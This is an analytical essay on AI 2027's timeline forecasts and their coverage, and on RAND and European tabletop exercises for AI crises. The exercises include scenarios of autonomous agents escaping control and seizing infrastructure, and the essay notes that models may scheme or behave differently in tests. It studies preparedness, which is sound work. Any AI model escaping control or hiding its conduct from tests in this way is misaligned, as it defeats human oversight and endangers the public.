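The AGI dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which gives both men's median forecasts going back several years. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and had moved to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's coding forecast moved from 2030 to 2032, but the delay was longer than two years because the 2032 date is for an easier milestone.

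The uncertainty was also much wider than any of these dates suggests. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, but *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, published with the scenario, gives later median dates: 2030 from Lifland, 2028 from his co-author Nikola Jurkovic, and 2033 from three professional forecasters at FutureSearch. Lifland's 80 per cent range ran from 2026 to after 2050.

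Since then the dates have moved in both directions. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows the authors' median dates for the coding milestone moving later during 2025, towards FutureSearch's more cautious estimate, then jumping earlier in the first quarter of 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague report that their dates have since moved slightly earlier again. Their most likely dates have changed less than their medians. Lifland told AXRP, using figures from before the spring revision, that he and Kokotajlo still considered 2028 or 2029 the most likely year for AGI, and that Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 20 per cent.

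### What the newspapers reported

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates, and several newspapers covered the change. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In January the AI Futures Project listed three kinds of mistake in this coverage:

- The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.
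- The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Mirror* compared the old mode with a new date based on medians.
- The same four took the date on the new model's website for Kokotajlo's, when it came from Lifland's assumptions.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. The second mistake, measuring from the scenario's 2027 instead, makes the delay look like three and a half years.

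The authors accepted part of the blame, admitting that "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". They wrote to each publication, but according to the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, only one replied, and it denied making any mistake.

They had already tried to prevent this. In a note added to the foreword on 22 November 2025, they wrote that "we don't know exactly when AGI will be built" and explained that 2027 was their mode and their medians were somewhat later. The note evidently didn't prevent the mistakes in the later articles about the December model, though the journalists may never have reopened a website they had first read in April.

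Kokotajlo had also given journalists some reason to think he was confident. In a *New York Times* column from April 2025, reprinted as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he says "We predict" that AI systems will be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". His median was 2028, so he thought this less likely than not, but the only sign of that in his sentence is "or so".

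The title has the same effect. Lifland told AXRP that it made people focus on the year more than the team had expected, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the median. When a reader complained that using the mode felt disingenuous, he replied that any date between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles was acceptable if the authors were open about it. That is a reasonable standard for choosing when to set a story, but a title has no room for the explanation, and many more people saw the title than the supplement with the medians.

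A reader commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that Kokotajlo had told everyone there was a year left, "maybe two". Kokotajlo called this uncharitable, since the team had always published probabilities spread over several years. The reader replied that 2027 had become Kokotajlo's "claim to fame", whatever he intended, and suggested a tracker on the front page to show how the forecast was changing.

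### The argument over the timeline model

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal, and it concerned the computer model behind the coding forecast. One version of the model used the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that this horizon was growing exponentially. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent success, decided what horizon a superhuman coder would need, and calculated when the trend would reach it.

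They gave a weight of 40 to 45 per cent to a "superexponential" version of the trend, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time is then a geometric series:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

However many doublings there are, they all fit into 45 months:

| Doublings | Time horizon reached | Months, if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months, if each takes 10% less |
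|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29 |
| 20 | About 130 working years | 90 | 40 |
| 30 | About 134,000 working years | 135 | 43 |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 45 |

So on this curve the superhuman coder arrives before the end of 2029, regardless of what AI systems can do today or how demanding the definition is. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Titotal accepted that such a curve might be a fair approximation over a short period, but saw no good evidence for choosing it. The original model also treated the 10 per cent as exact, even though the result depended heavily on it.

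Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They removed one of their arguments for faster growth, and agreed that a graph they had shared on social media didn't show what the model typically produced. But they defended the general shape of the curve. They argued that an AI system that can do 100-year tasks probably needs few new skills to do 1,000-year tasks, whereas going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks is harder. They also maintained that their model was the least bad one available. A revised version gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of the superhuman coder, and still gave a 25 to 40 per cent chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027.

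They first replied that the criticism would not move their overall estimate much, then edited the reply to say that it might. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median estimate for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the replacement model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had.

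Titotal's criticism weakens the calculations more than the claim that 2027 was possible. Kokotajlo had been expecting AGI around 2027 since 2022, well before anyone built the model. The intuition of someone with a good record is evidence, but of a different kind from a trend in data, and a reader who saw graphs and simulations could easily have confused the two. Lifland conceded that the forecast should have been clearer about how much it relied on judgement.

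*Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains why FutureSearch's forecasters, who had raised doubts from the start, expected the superhuman coder years later than AI 2027's authors did. The supplement to AI 2027 included both estimates side by side, so its readers could easily see that informed people disagreed.

### Checking the story against events

Because AI 2027 gives dates, it can be compared with what has happened. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that real progress has been roughly 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. An event that the scenario places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 28 months at 75 per cent of the pace and arrive in August 2027. At 60 per cent, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. Kokotajlo uses this calculation as one of his ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, and gets mid-2027 at 75 per cent and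 early 2028 at 60 per cent.

AI 2027 predicted technology better than politics. The authors think the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. They consider the next one, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss because they see no sign that China has merged its AI companies into one national project. They also expected AI to become a much bigger public concern than surveys showed, which they call their largest error, though they wonder whether they picked the wrong survey question. In the scenario, OpenBrain can by now defend against criminal hackers and disloyal employees. The authors don't think Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that standard, since neither is yet secure against its own AI agents.

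The authors assigned these marks themselves, and the overall percentage depends on which measures they include and how they average them. For the latest update they dropped some predictions whose dates had passed, which makes sense for measuring the current pace but would be wrong in a final score.

A good match so far is also weak evidence for the most important part of the story, as it was with the climate pathways. AI 2027 said in 2025 that its forecast through the end of 2026 mostly extended existing trends, and that uncertainty grew sharply after that, when AI begins to speed up its own development. It said the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. People who expect no such acceleration could have predicted much the same 2026.

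The 2027 claims will soon be easy to score, but the result will depend on which claim people score. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, a forecast that gave it a 20 per cent chance gets a Brier score of 0.04, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If "We predict" is read as a certainty, the score is 1. Critics will probably treat the prediction as a certainty, while the authors will probably point to the 20 per cent.

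### Whether to attach a probability

Planners who only want to test a fuel reserve can leave out the probability, as long as they say so. But if authors call a scenario their best guess, readers need to know its probability, because a best guess might have a 90 per cent chance of being right or, as in the invented forecast, 20 per cent.

A scenario should be published with a probability for its milestone rather than for the whole story. A detailed story has almost no chance of coming true in full, because the probabilities of its steps multiply. If AI 2027 had printed such a low figure on its first page, many people would have concluded that AGI itself was almost impossible.

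The main argument against giving numbers is that they can make guesswork look like measurement, as titotal thought the timeline model did. A range helps if it is as wide as the authors' real uncertainty. *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for planning around a wide spread of dates instead of a single one.

Authors may also fear that admitting uncertainty will damage their credibility. Lifland worried about this with readers who aren't used to so many caveats. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles, David Spiegelhalter, Alexandra Freeman and colleagues published five experiments on the question, one of them run on the BBC News website. Adding uncertainty to a published figure reduced people's trust in it only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words instead of numbers. They tested figures such as unemployment, which are much less contentious than the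 date of AGI, but their results suggest that "a 25 per cent chance by the end of 2027" would reduce trust less than a paragraph of vague warnings.

### Whether to give dates

The dates in AI 2027 made it possible to find that progress was running at about three-quarters of the scenario's speed, and that the China chapter was wrong for mid-2026. A warning that AI will overtake people "soon" can't be proved wrong this way. Dates also force writers to decide what happens first.

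If a scenario's date passes without the events it describes, people may reject the whole scenario. One reader of *AI 2027* warned that if 2027 is uneventful, many people will say its authors are always wrong, even if the same events happen in 2030. He would have chosen a date between 2028 and 2030. The reply was that people who see a serious risk of something happening very soon should say so, even if they think it less likely than not.

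Putting the date inside the document instead of in the title makes both concerns easier to address. Writers could also count time from an event instead of using calendar dates. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence comes about a year after AI automates coding. If the chapters were called "month 1" and "month 12", people could still test that claim whenever coding automation arrived, and a late start wouldn't seem to refute it. The writers would then need to publish a separate forecast of when coding automation would arrive. But nobody could have graded the chapters on 2025 and 2026, which have been the useful ones so far. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, still has the year in its title.

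### One story or several

The team wrote a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too confident of disaster, and partly to work out what success would require. They tried for some time to write a version in which people slowed down for long enough to be safe, but couldn't make the politics believable, a difficulty they might not have discovered by writing only the race ending.

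But the second ending couldn't correct the impression about the date, because the two endings split only in late 2027, after AI has surpassed its developers. AGI therefore arrives in the same year in both. To show that its authors were unsure when AGI would arrive, AI 2027 needed a version in which it arrived in, say, 2032, or one in which progress stalled.

Writing full alternative scenarios takes a lot of work. The AI 2027 team found even a one-year change too much work, and although they offered prizes for other people's scenarios, Lifland was disappointed with the entries. Several stories can also mislead, as they did when Tetlock's experts gave too much probability to each. An option that takes less work is to publish one full story, a page on each of two or three variants, and a probability for each group of futures, including one for everything the writers haven't described.

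An extra ending can also confuse readers about its purpose. AI 2027 needed a note saying that its slowdown ending was not a recommendation. Lifland described the team's next scenario as partly prescriptive, with the American government acting as the team hopes it would, so some readers may mistake a recommendation for a prediction.

### Where to put the condition

At publication, the caveats about the date were in footnotes, in the supplements and in Alexander's blog post. Moving them to the foreword was an improvement, but there is little reason to expect a label to have much effect on readers who are absorbed in a story. In experiments that Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published in 2000, readers who were more absorbed in a story held beliefs closer to it afterwards, and telling them that the story was fact or fiction generally made no difference. Green and Brock weren't testing forecasts,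 and a note that gives a probability is more informative than the word "fiction". But nobody seems to have tested whether the foreword to *AI 2027* changed what its readers believed.

On the website for the new model, a note beside the graph said that the dates came from Lifland's assumptions, but four newspapers still attributed them to Kokotajlo. The default has since changed to Kokotajlo's assumptions, so a journalist who ignores the note will now attribute the dates correctly. NORAD did something similar when it moved its tests to a separate facility.

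Writers can do the same with sentences by putting the probability or the "if" in the one people are most likely to quote, so that the claim is hard to repeat without it. In his 2025 interview, Kokotajlo could have said that AI was as likely as not to overtake people by 2028, which was what he believed and is nearly as striking as what he did say.

Writers first need to agree on what condition their dates depend on. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that it had never been clear whether the dates in *AI 2027* allowed for governments slowing AI down. The supplementary material implied that they did, while some of the forecasters assumed the opposite. The dates now apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

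Making the forecasts conditional on no slowdown makes them clearer but also easier to misread, because journalists may leave out the condition, as some did with Operation Yellowhammer. If there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to keep AGI from arriving by 2030, a conditional forecast of 50 per cent for that date means an overall chance of only 35 per cent. If a slowdown does happen, nobody will be able to score the forecast, so the authors should also publish how likely they think a slowdown is.

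## Exercises on catastrophic AI failures, and what they found

The AI 2027 team used tabletop exercises to help write a story. Governments and research institutes have run similar exercises to find out what officials would need if an AI system caused a disaster.

On 13 June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held what it described as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists, from government agencies and companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, spent four hours responding to a simulated incident in an AI-enabled system. CISA held a second exercise that September and used both to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025.

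The playbook sets out what companies should tell the agency after an incident, though they can choose not to share, and how the agency will pass the information on. Few exercises lead to anything so definite. The playbook could help a company after someone tampers with its model, but it would be much less useful to a cabinet deciding whether to disconnect part of the power grid from the internet, the kind of decision RAND has been giving players since 2025.

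### The "Day After" format

RAND researchers developed the "Day After" exercise in the early 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1995 they used it to study attacks on computer networks. In the original, players first dealt with a growing crisis, then with the aftermath of the worst outcome, and finally returned to the present to discuss what the government should do.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that RAND uses for AI. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and runs the meeting. Each player represents a department but doesn't have to imitate its actual leader. The exercise takes two hours and nobody has to prepare, so RAND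 can repeat it with many groups.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis. They work out what it means for national security, discuss options supposedly drawn up by their staffs, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the process. The facilitator then asks them to reconsider their first response. Only some groups also consider what could have prevented the crisis.

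RAND sets each crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and leaves the rest of the world much as it is today. Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's effects could be so large, and are so uncertain, that governments probably can't rely mainly on making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises instead. The case for the format partly depends on this prediction. If governments can act earlier, exercises that begin before anything has gone wrong would be more valuable.

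RAND calls these events both exercises and games. By Sabin's criteria they are tabletop exercises, because nobody plays the enemy and the designers write the second turn in advance. Players can learn what they would want to do, but not whether it would work.

### The Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The scenario concerns loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining it is very costly or impossible. The players don't know at first that they are facing a loss of control. They learn that a huge cyberattack has struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the government can't tell who is responsible.

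All four groups argued about who had done it, because the answer changed what they wanted to do:

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| AI agents that nobody controls | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading |

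The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. If the committee thought that China and uncontrolled agents were equally likely to be behind the attack, it would have an even chance of choosing the wrong response. Waiting for better evidence would give the agents more time to spread. Players in every run therefore suggested that the government invest in tracing AI-enabled attacks faster.

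The players also looked for "no-regret" measures, worth taking whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. The label suits strengthening defences better than isolating data centres, because isolating a centre that turns out to be clean could cut a hospital off from its patients' records for no benefit. The players knew that emergency measures would cause wider economic and social harm, and asked for estimates of it.

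Every group wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could. The players didn't know which machines were most at risk, or how to coordinate a shutdown with the many companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. A remote off switch might fail on a machine the attacker controlled, so some players suggested building in physical switches. Two groups that went back to consider prevention worried that putting such switches in so many products could threaten security and civil rights.

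In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through networks worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. All four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four also wanted to work with other countries, including China, and thought a private channel to Beijing, set up beforehand, would help. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the world's telecommunications, so the government would have no safe way to contact anyone.

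Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy machines that could be dangerous. Others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached agreement, though both thought the government should have its messages ready.

Smith and colleagues list three priorities that came out of the four runs:

- a way to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, perhaps in partnership with AI companies, which employ most of the experts
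- secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure
- a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they do in the second turn, so all of this would have to exist before the crisis.

These are sensible requests, but the scenario made some of them almost inevitable. If designers tell players that nobody knows who attacked, the players will ask for better ways to find out. The disagreement over China is more informative. The designers withheld the attacker's identity, but the players themselves concluded that the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. A real cabinet could discuss that problem in advance.

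RAND's scenario set the attack in late 2025 or early 2026. No such attack happened in that period, but that doesn't make a backup for the water system any less useful.

### Other crises in the same format

RAND has used the format for many other crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs with 119 participants. In that scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

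RAND ran the largest series of games on loss of control, with 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026. The series used five scenarios: Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, and Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula. In all five, AI has advanced faster than governments' ability to govern it, and players have to recommend immediate and longer-term responses.

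*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, describes six sessions of the wargame Cyber Surprise. In the game's scenario, American intelligence learns that LING MAO, a Chinese AI system, is finding and repairing software flaws so quickly that the United States is losing its secret access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications, and disruption cripples Taiwan's networks as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing, but the system may have escaped its operators' control, or a third party may be exploiting the confusion.

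The seven Societal Warfare games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, begin with public anger instead of a technical failure. In the scenario described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' grievances about AI safety and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers.

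RAND Europe ran tabletop exercises for serving officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, one in each country, with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in each exercise. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government has publicly backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks.

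In the first turn, the ministers can pressure FlowGPT's developer, though that means admitting their own mistake and damaging a company they regard as a national asset. In the second, an equally capable competitor with few safeguards appears. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, so no company can withdraw it. This change is well designed because it shows officials which parts of their response depended on having a developer to call.

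RAND has also published *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*, on 17 games held or set in Europe, and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, on 26 games about economic disruption. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) covers a separate game about how AGI might change relations between states.

### Which gaps recur

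Four problems come up repeatedly: finding out who is responsible, knowing who has the authority to act, getting information from AI developers, and talking to the public. The table shows which exercises had each problem among their main findings. A dash means the problem was not a main finding.

| Scenario | Attribution | Authority to act | Developers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Central in all four runs | Weak ability to order a targeted shutdown | Most AI experts work for them | Discussed in two runs |
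| Two Moonshots | — | Some responses would mean bypassing normal procedures | Hard to judge a company's claim to have reached AGI | — |
| Cyber Surprise | Never settled | — | Little knowledge of comparable American models | — |
| Societal Warfare | Too slow to be useful | Poor coordination between federal and state officials | Partnerships needed before a crisis | Many already distrust government and AI firms |
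| European exercises | — | No agreed point at which an incident becomes a national crisis | Government relied on the developer's own risk assessment | Specific advice for those most exposed worked best |

Attribution was a major problem in the three scenarios whose designers had hidden or blurred the attacker's identity. In the European exercises, the ministers knew that criminals were misusing FlowGPT and spent their time on other questions. The designers' choices largely explain why attribution recurs as a problem, though it still matters because real attackers hide too.

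The finding that governments know too little about AI models is better supported, because it came up in exercises on crises that otherwise have little in common. Players in the economic games also wanted governments to evaluate advanced AI themselves instead of relying on companies' reports. Someone can check for this gap without another exercise, by asking whether an agency has the staff, computers and legal right to test a particular model. The answer will differ between countries, and Britain already has an institute for this work.

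American and European players faced different questions of authority. The Americans worried about coordination between federal and state officials, and about shutting down machines that private companies own. The Europeans had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, and Shamir and colleagues found that participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A government could easily fix this by writing down a trigger, as the island's ministry might for rationing fuel. For example, it could declare a crisis if attacks have disabled hospitals in three regions, or if the developer can't stop the misuse within a day.

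None of these gaps is specific to AI. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026) describes a wargame in which hackers attack American banks, ports and the electricity grid while the country fights China over Taiwan. Its players also struggled to tell who was responsible and which level of government should act, and they wanted plans that connected local action to national policy. A government that solved these problems for ordinary cyberattacks would be better prepared for AI agents too, but officials learn little that is specific to AI from an AI exercise that finds the same problems again.

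Other findings depend on the scenario. Viral Uplift's players gave the highest priority to monitoring for new diseases, while players in the economic games worried about tax revenue and unemployment benefits. The Europeans debated what to do about a national champion because the designers had included one in the scenario.

Attitudes to China varied even more. In Robot Insurgency, all four groups wanted China's help once they knew that uncontrolled agents were to blame. In Cyber Surprise, many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use America's remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. The committee and format were the same, but China was a possible ally in the first scenario and a rival with a sudden advantage in the second. Neither result is much of a guide to how the US government would treat China in a real AI crisis.

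Players sometimes disagreed within a single scenario. In Two Moonshots, those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow China's, while those more worried about dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues also found that people's advice depended on what they thought "AGI" meant and how much time they had. A briefing on those questions before a crisis might save a real committee several hours, though it would not settle the disagreement over values.

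### Players, notes and money

A cabinet meeting would look rather different from most of the Robot Insurgency runs. Adding up the figures that Smith and colleagues give for each run:

| Run | Current or former senior officials | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
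| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had the kind of government experience RAND was looking for, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND wanted a wide range of people because nobody knows which experience will matter in an AGI crisis, and a junior analyst may well spot a gap that a former deputy secretary misses. But a group of analysts can't show how ministers would behave under pressure.

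RAND also invited many of the officials because they worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it. They may be quicker than a real cabinet to accept that uncontrolled AI agents are attacking the country. A president's advisers might spend the first day doubting it, and these exercises could easily miss that delay. The European exercises are stronger in this respect, because all the players were senior officials. But they were designed to help officials engage with the risks, so they may not be good evidence of how governments behave.

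The findings are based on what players said rather than on what happened to them in the games. Note-takers recorded the issues players raised, as well as capabilities and plans that the discussion implied would be useful. RAND analysts then decided from the notes which issues had mattered most, and another team might have chosen differently. For the economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, then had the results reviewed for accuracy.

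This method can identify what a group of informed people would ask for, but it is a poor way to learn about people who didn't take part. In its summary of the Societal Warfare games, RAND says players found that hostile messages succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI firms, not because the messages were convincing. That may be true, but no members of the public took part as a test audience, so the finding is the players' opinion about how the public would react.

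Four runs could also easily miss an issue that only some groups would raise. The later series are larger, but their totals overlap. Adding the figures from RAND's reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift, loss of control, Societal Warfare, Europe and the economy gives 96 games, but Business and Civil Society games appear in both of the 26-game series, whose dates overlap, and some European games may also appear twice. The reports are also not independent. Gregory Smith is an author of at least five of them, and the teams share a format and a way of taking notes, so they may share blind spots.

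RAND acknowledges several of these limits. Smith and colleagues call their report an "initial view" and say their list of capabilities is not exhaustive. They made small changes to the scenario between runs, and they plan to judge which policies are best only after a large enough number of runs. They also propose giving future players some of what earlier players asked for, such as a fast way to trace the attack. That would improve the exercise, because if players who knew the culprit on the first day still couldn't agree on a response, better attribution would look less valuable than it does now.

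Rich Girven, who works on the series at RAND, compares the games to the feedback that keeps a machine under control, and says they bring structured feedback into a field that is "still largely speculative". The comparison is generous, because the feedback in these games comes from people reacting to a story that RAND wrote rather than from a measurement of real conditions, such as a thermostat's reading of the room temperature.

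The Robot Insurgency report lists as funding gifts made or recommended by Open Philanthropy, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, among others. Several of these donors have supported work on catastrophic AI risk for years, and Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. RAND states that its researchers initiated the work independently and that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". Colleagues at RAND reviewed the report before publication.

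There is no evidence that donors changed any finding, but funders can affect a field by paying for some subjects and not others. A donor who worries about uncontrolled AI doesn't need to influence the conclusions of Robot Insurgency, because the exercise starts from the assumption that AI is uncontrolled. The main risk is that readers will treat the number of such exercises as a sign of how likely the danger is. RAND says it funded its Societal Warfare and economic reports from its own resources, including unrestricted gifts. Those games also led to calls for more government knowledge of advanced AI, which makes it a little less likely that this recommendation reflects particular donors' concerns.

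### What the companies rehearse

AI companies have published much less about their own exercises. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a safety policy from December 2023, recommended a safety drill at least once a year. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy promised exercises to prepare for incidents such as a security breach involving a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

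On 9 October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a possible catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of the report, describes the planning as largely political. The planners assume that Democrats will be stronger after the midterm elections and will move fast to shut down AI. The companies are focusing on educating members of Congress because they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first disaster.

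This resembles Shell's scenarios more than RAND's exercises, since the companies are asking how other people will react and what that will mean for their business. Those are reasonable questions for a company, but the answers won't help an engineer stop a swarm of agents. OpenAI told Axios that it also runs preparedness exercises in which teams work through a range of scenarios. Anthropic declined to comment. Axios did not report who takes part in OpenAI's exercises or what the company has changed because of them, so outsiders can't judge how good the exercises are.

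An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". But Axios wrote that many top AI researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, and that many people in the industry expect one within six to 12 months. Both statements can be true, because the exercises are separate from the staff's own predictions.

Later coverage blurred the difference between planning for a catastrophe and forecasting one, in both directions. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* softened "inevitable" to "a serious possibility". Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI* said that the people building AI were preparing for it to go badly wrong "very soon", which makes the planning sound like a forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned that a swarm of AI agents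 could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the Entrepreneur article, Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called that idea "far-fetched".

The insiders' expectation is some evidence, since they may know about weaknesses that the public doesn't. But Axios didn't say how many of them held it or how confident they were, and their companies are trying to influence legislation. Nobody will be able to score the forecast in October 2027 without knowing what counts as a major event. Axios mentions a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. If a theft on that scale counts, the forecast came true before Axios published it, but the insiders may well be wrong if a major event has to be something like a long power cut across several American states.

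## What carries over from military planning to AI failures, and what does not

RAND's AI exercises reuse a format its researchers developed for nuclear crises. Planners can borrow much more from the military than this format, but methods that depend on knowing the enemy work less well when the danger is an AI system.

| Part of military planning | Use for an AI failure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
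| Finding out who decides | Good | The answer rarely depends on how likely the failure is |
| Testing legal powers and communications | Good | Officials can test both before anything happens |
| Agreeing on triggers in advance | Good, but mostly still to do | Warning signs are harder to read than troop movements |
| Preparing measures that help in many scenarios | Good in principle | Rankings of the measures are still tentative |
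| Modelling the enemy | Weak | An AI system has no doctrine and no order of battle (a list of units and equipment) |
| Adjudicating moves | Weak | Referees have few past cases to work from |
| Relying on stable equipment | Weak | AI systems' abilities change within months |
| Commanding the key assets | Weak | Companies own most of them |
| Playing the opponent | Weak | Players have to invent its aims and abilities |

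### What carries over

Mengesha and colleagues show that a government can work out what it would need in an event without knowing how likely the event is. In their example, an unreleased AI model copies itself from its developer's computers to rented ones. Officials can ask today who would notice, which agency would take charge, and which law would let them order a cloud company to shut the machines down.

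They recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already exist. Both steps require few resources. They cite research by Chatham House, a London think tank, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, although they needed to have them in place beforehand.

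Communications are also worth testing. In 1959 the US government set up the Critical Information Communications system, or CRITIC, to carry urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. In 1979, any official could write a warning, but only the National Security Agency could send it on. An automated system then delivered it to all recipients at once, overriding less urgent traffic. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar channel for warnings about dangerous AI capabilities, in case the US government ever takes over AGI development.

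An AI version would need a harder test because hostile agents might have compromised the telephone network, as players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise pointed out. Officials should try sending a warning with their ordinary telephones and email switched off.

Triggers for an emergency response to AI failures are less advanced. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should start an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts "indications and warning", the method intelligence staffs use to watch for an attack. It proposes seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception, and advises organisations to agree on their responses before AI systems cross critical thresholds.

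These signs are less dependable than military ones. A navy can't blockade an island without sending ships to sea, where satellites can see them. An AI system that schemes hides what it does, and Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests. It would be safer to base some triggers on effects that are harder to hide, such as a model running on unauthorised computers.

### What is weaker

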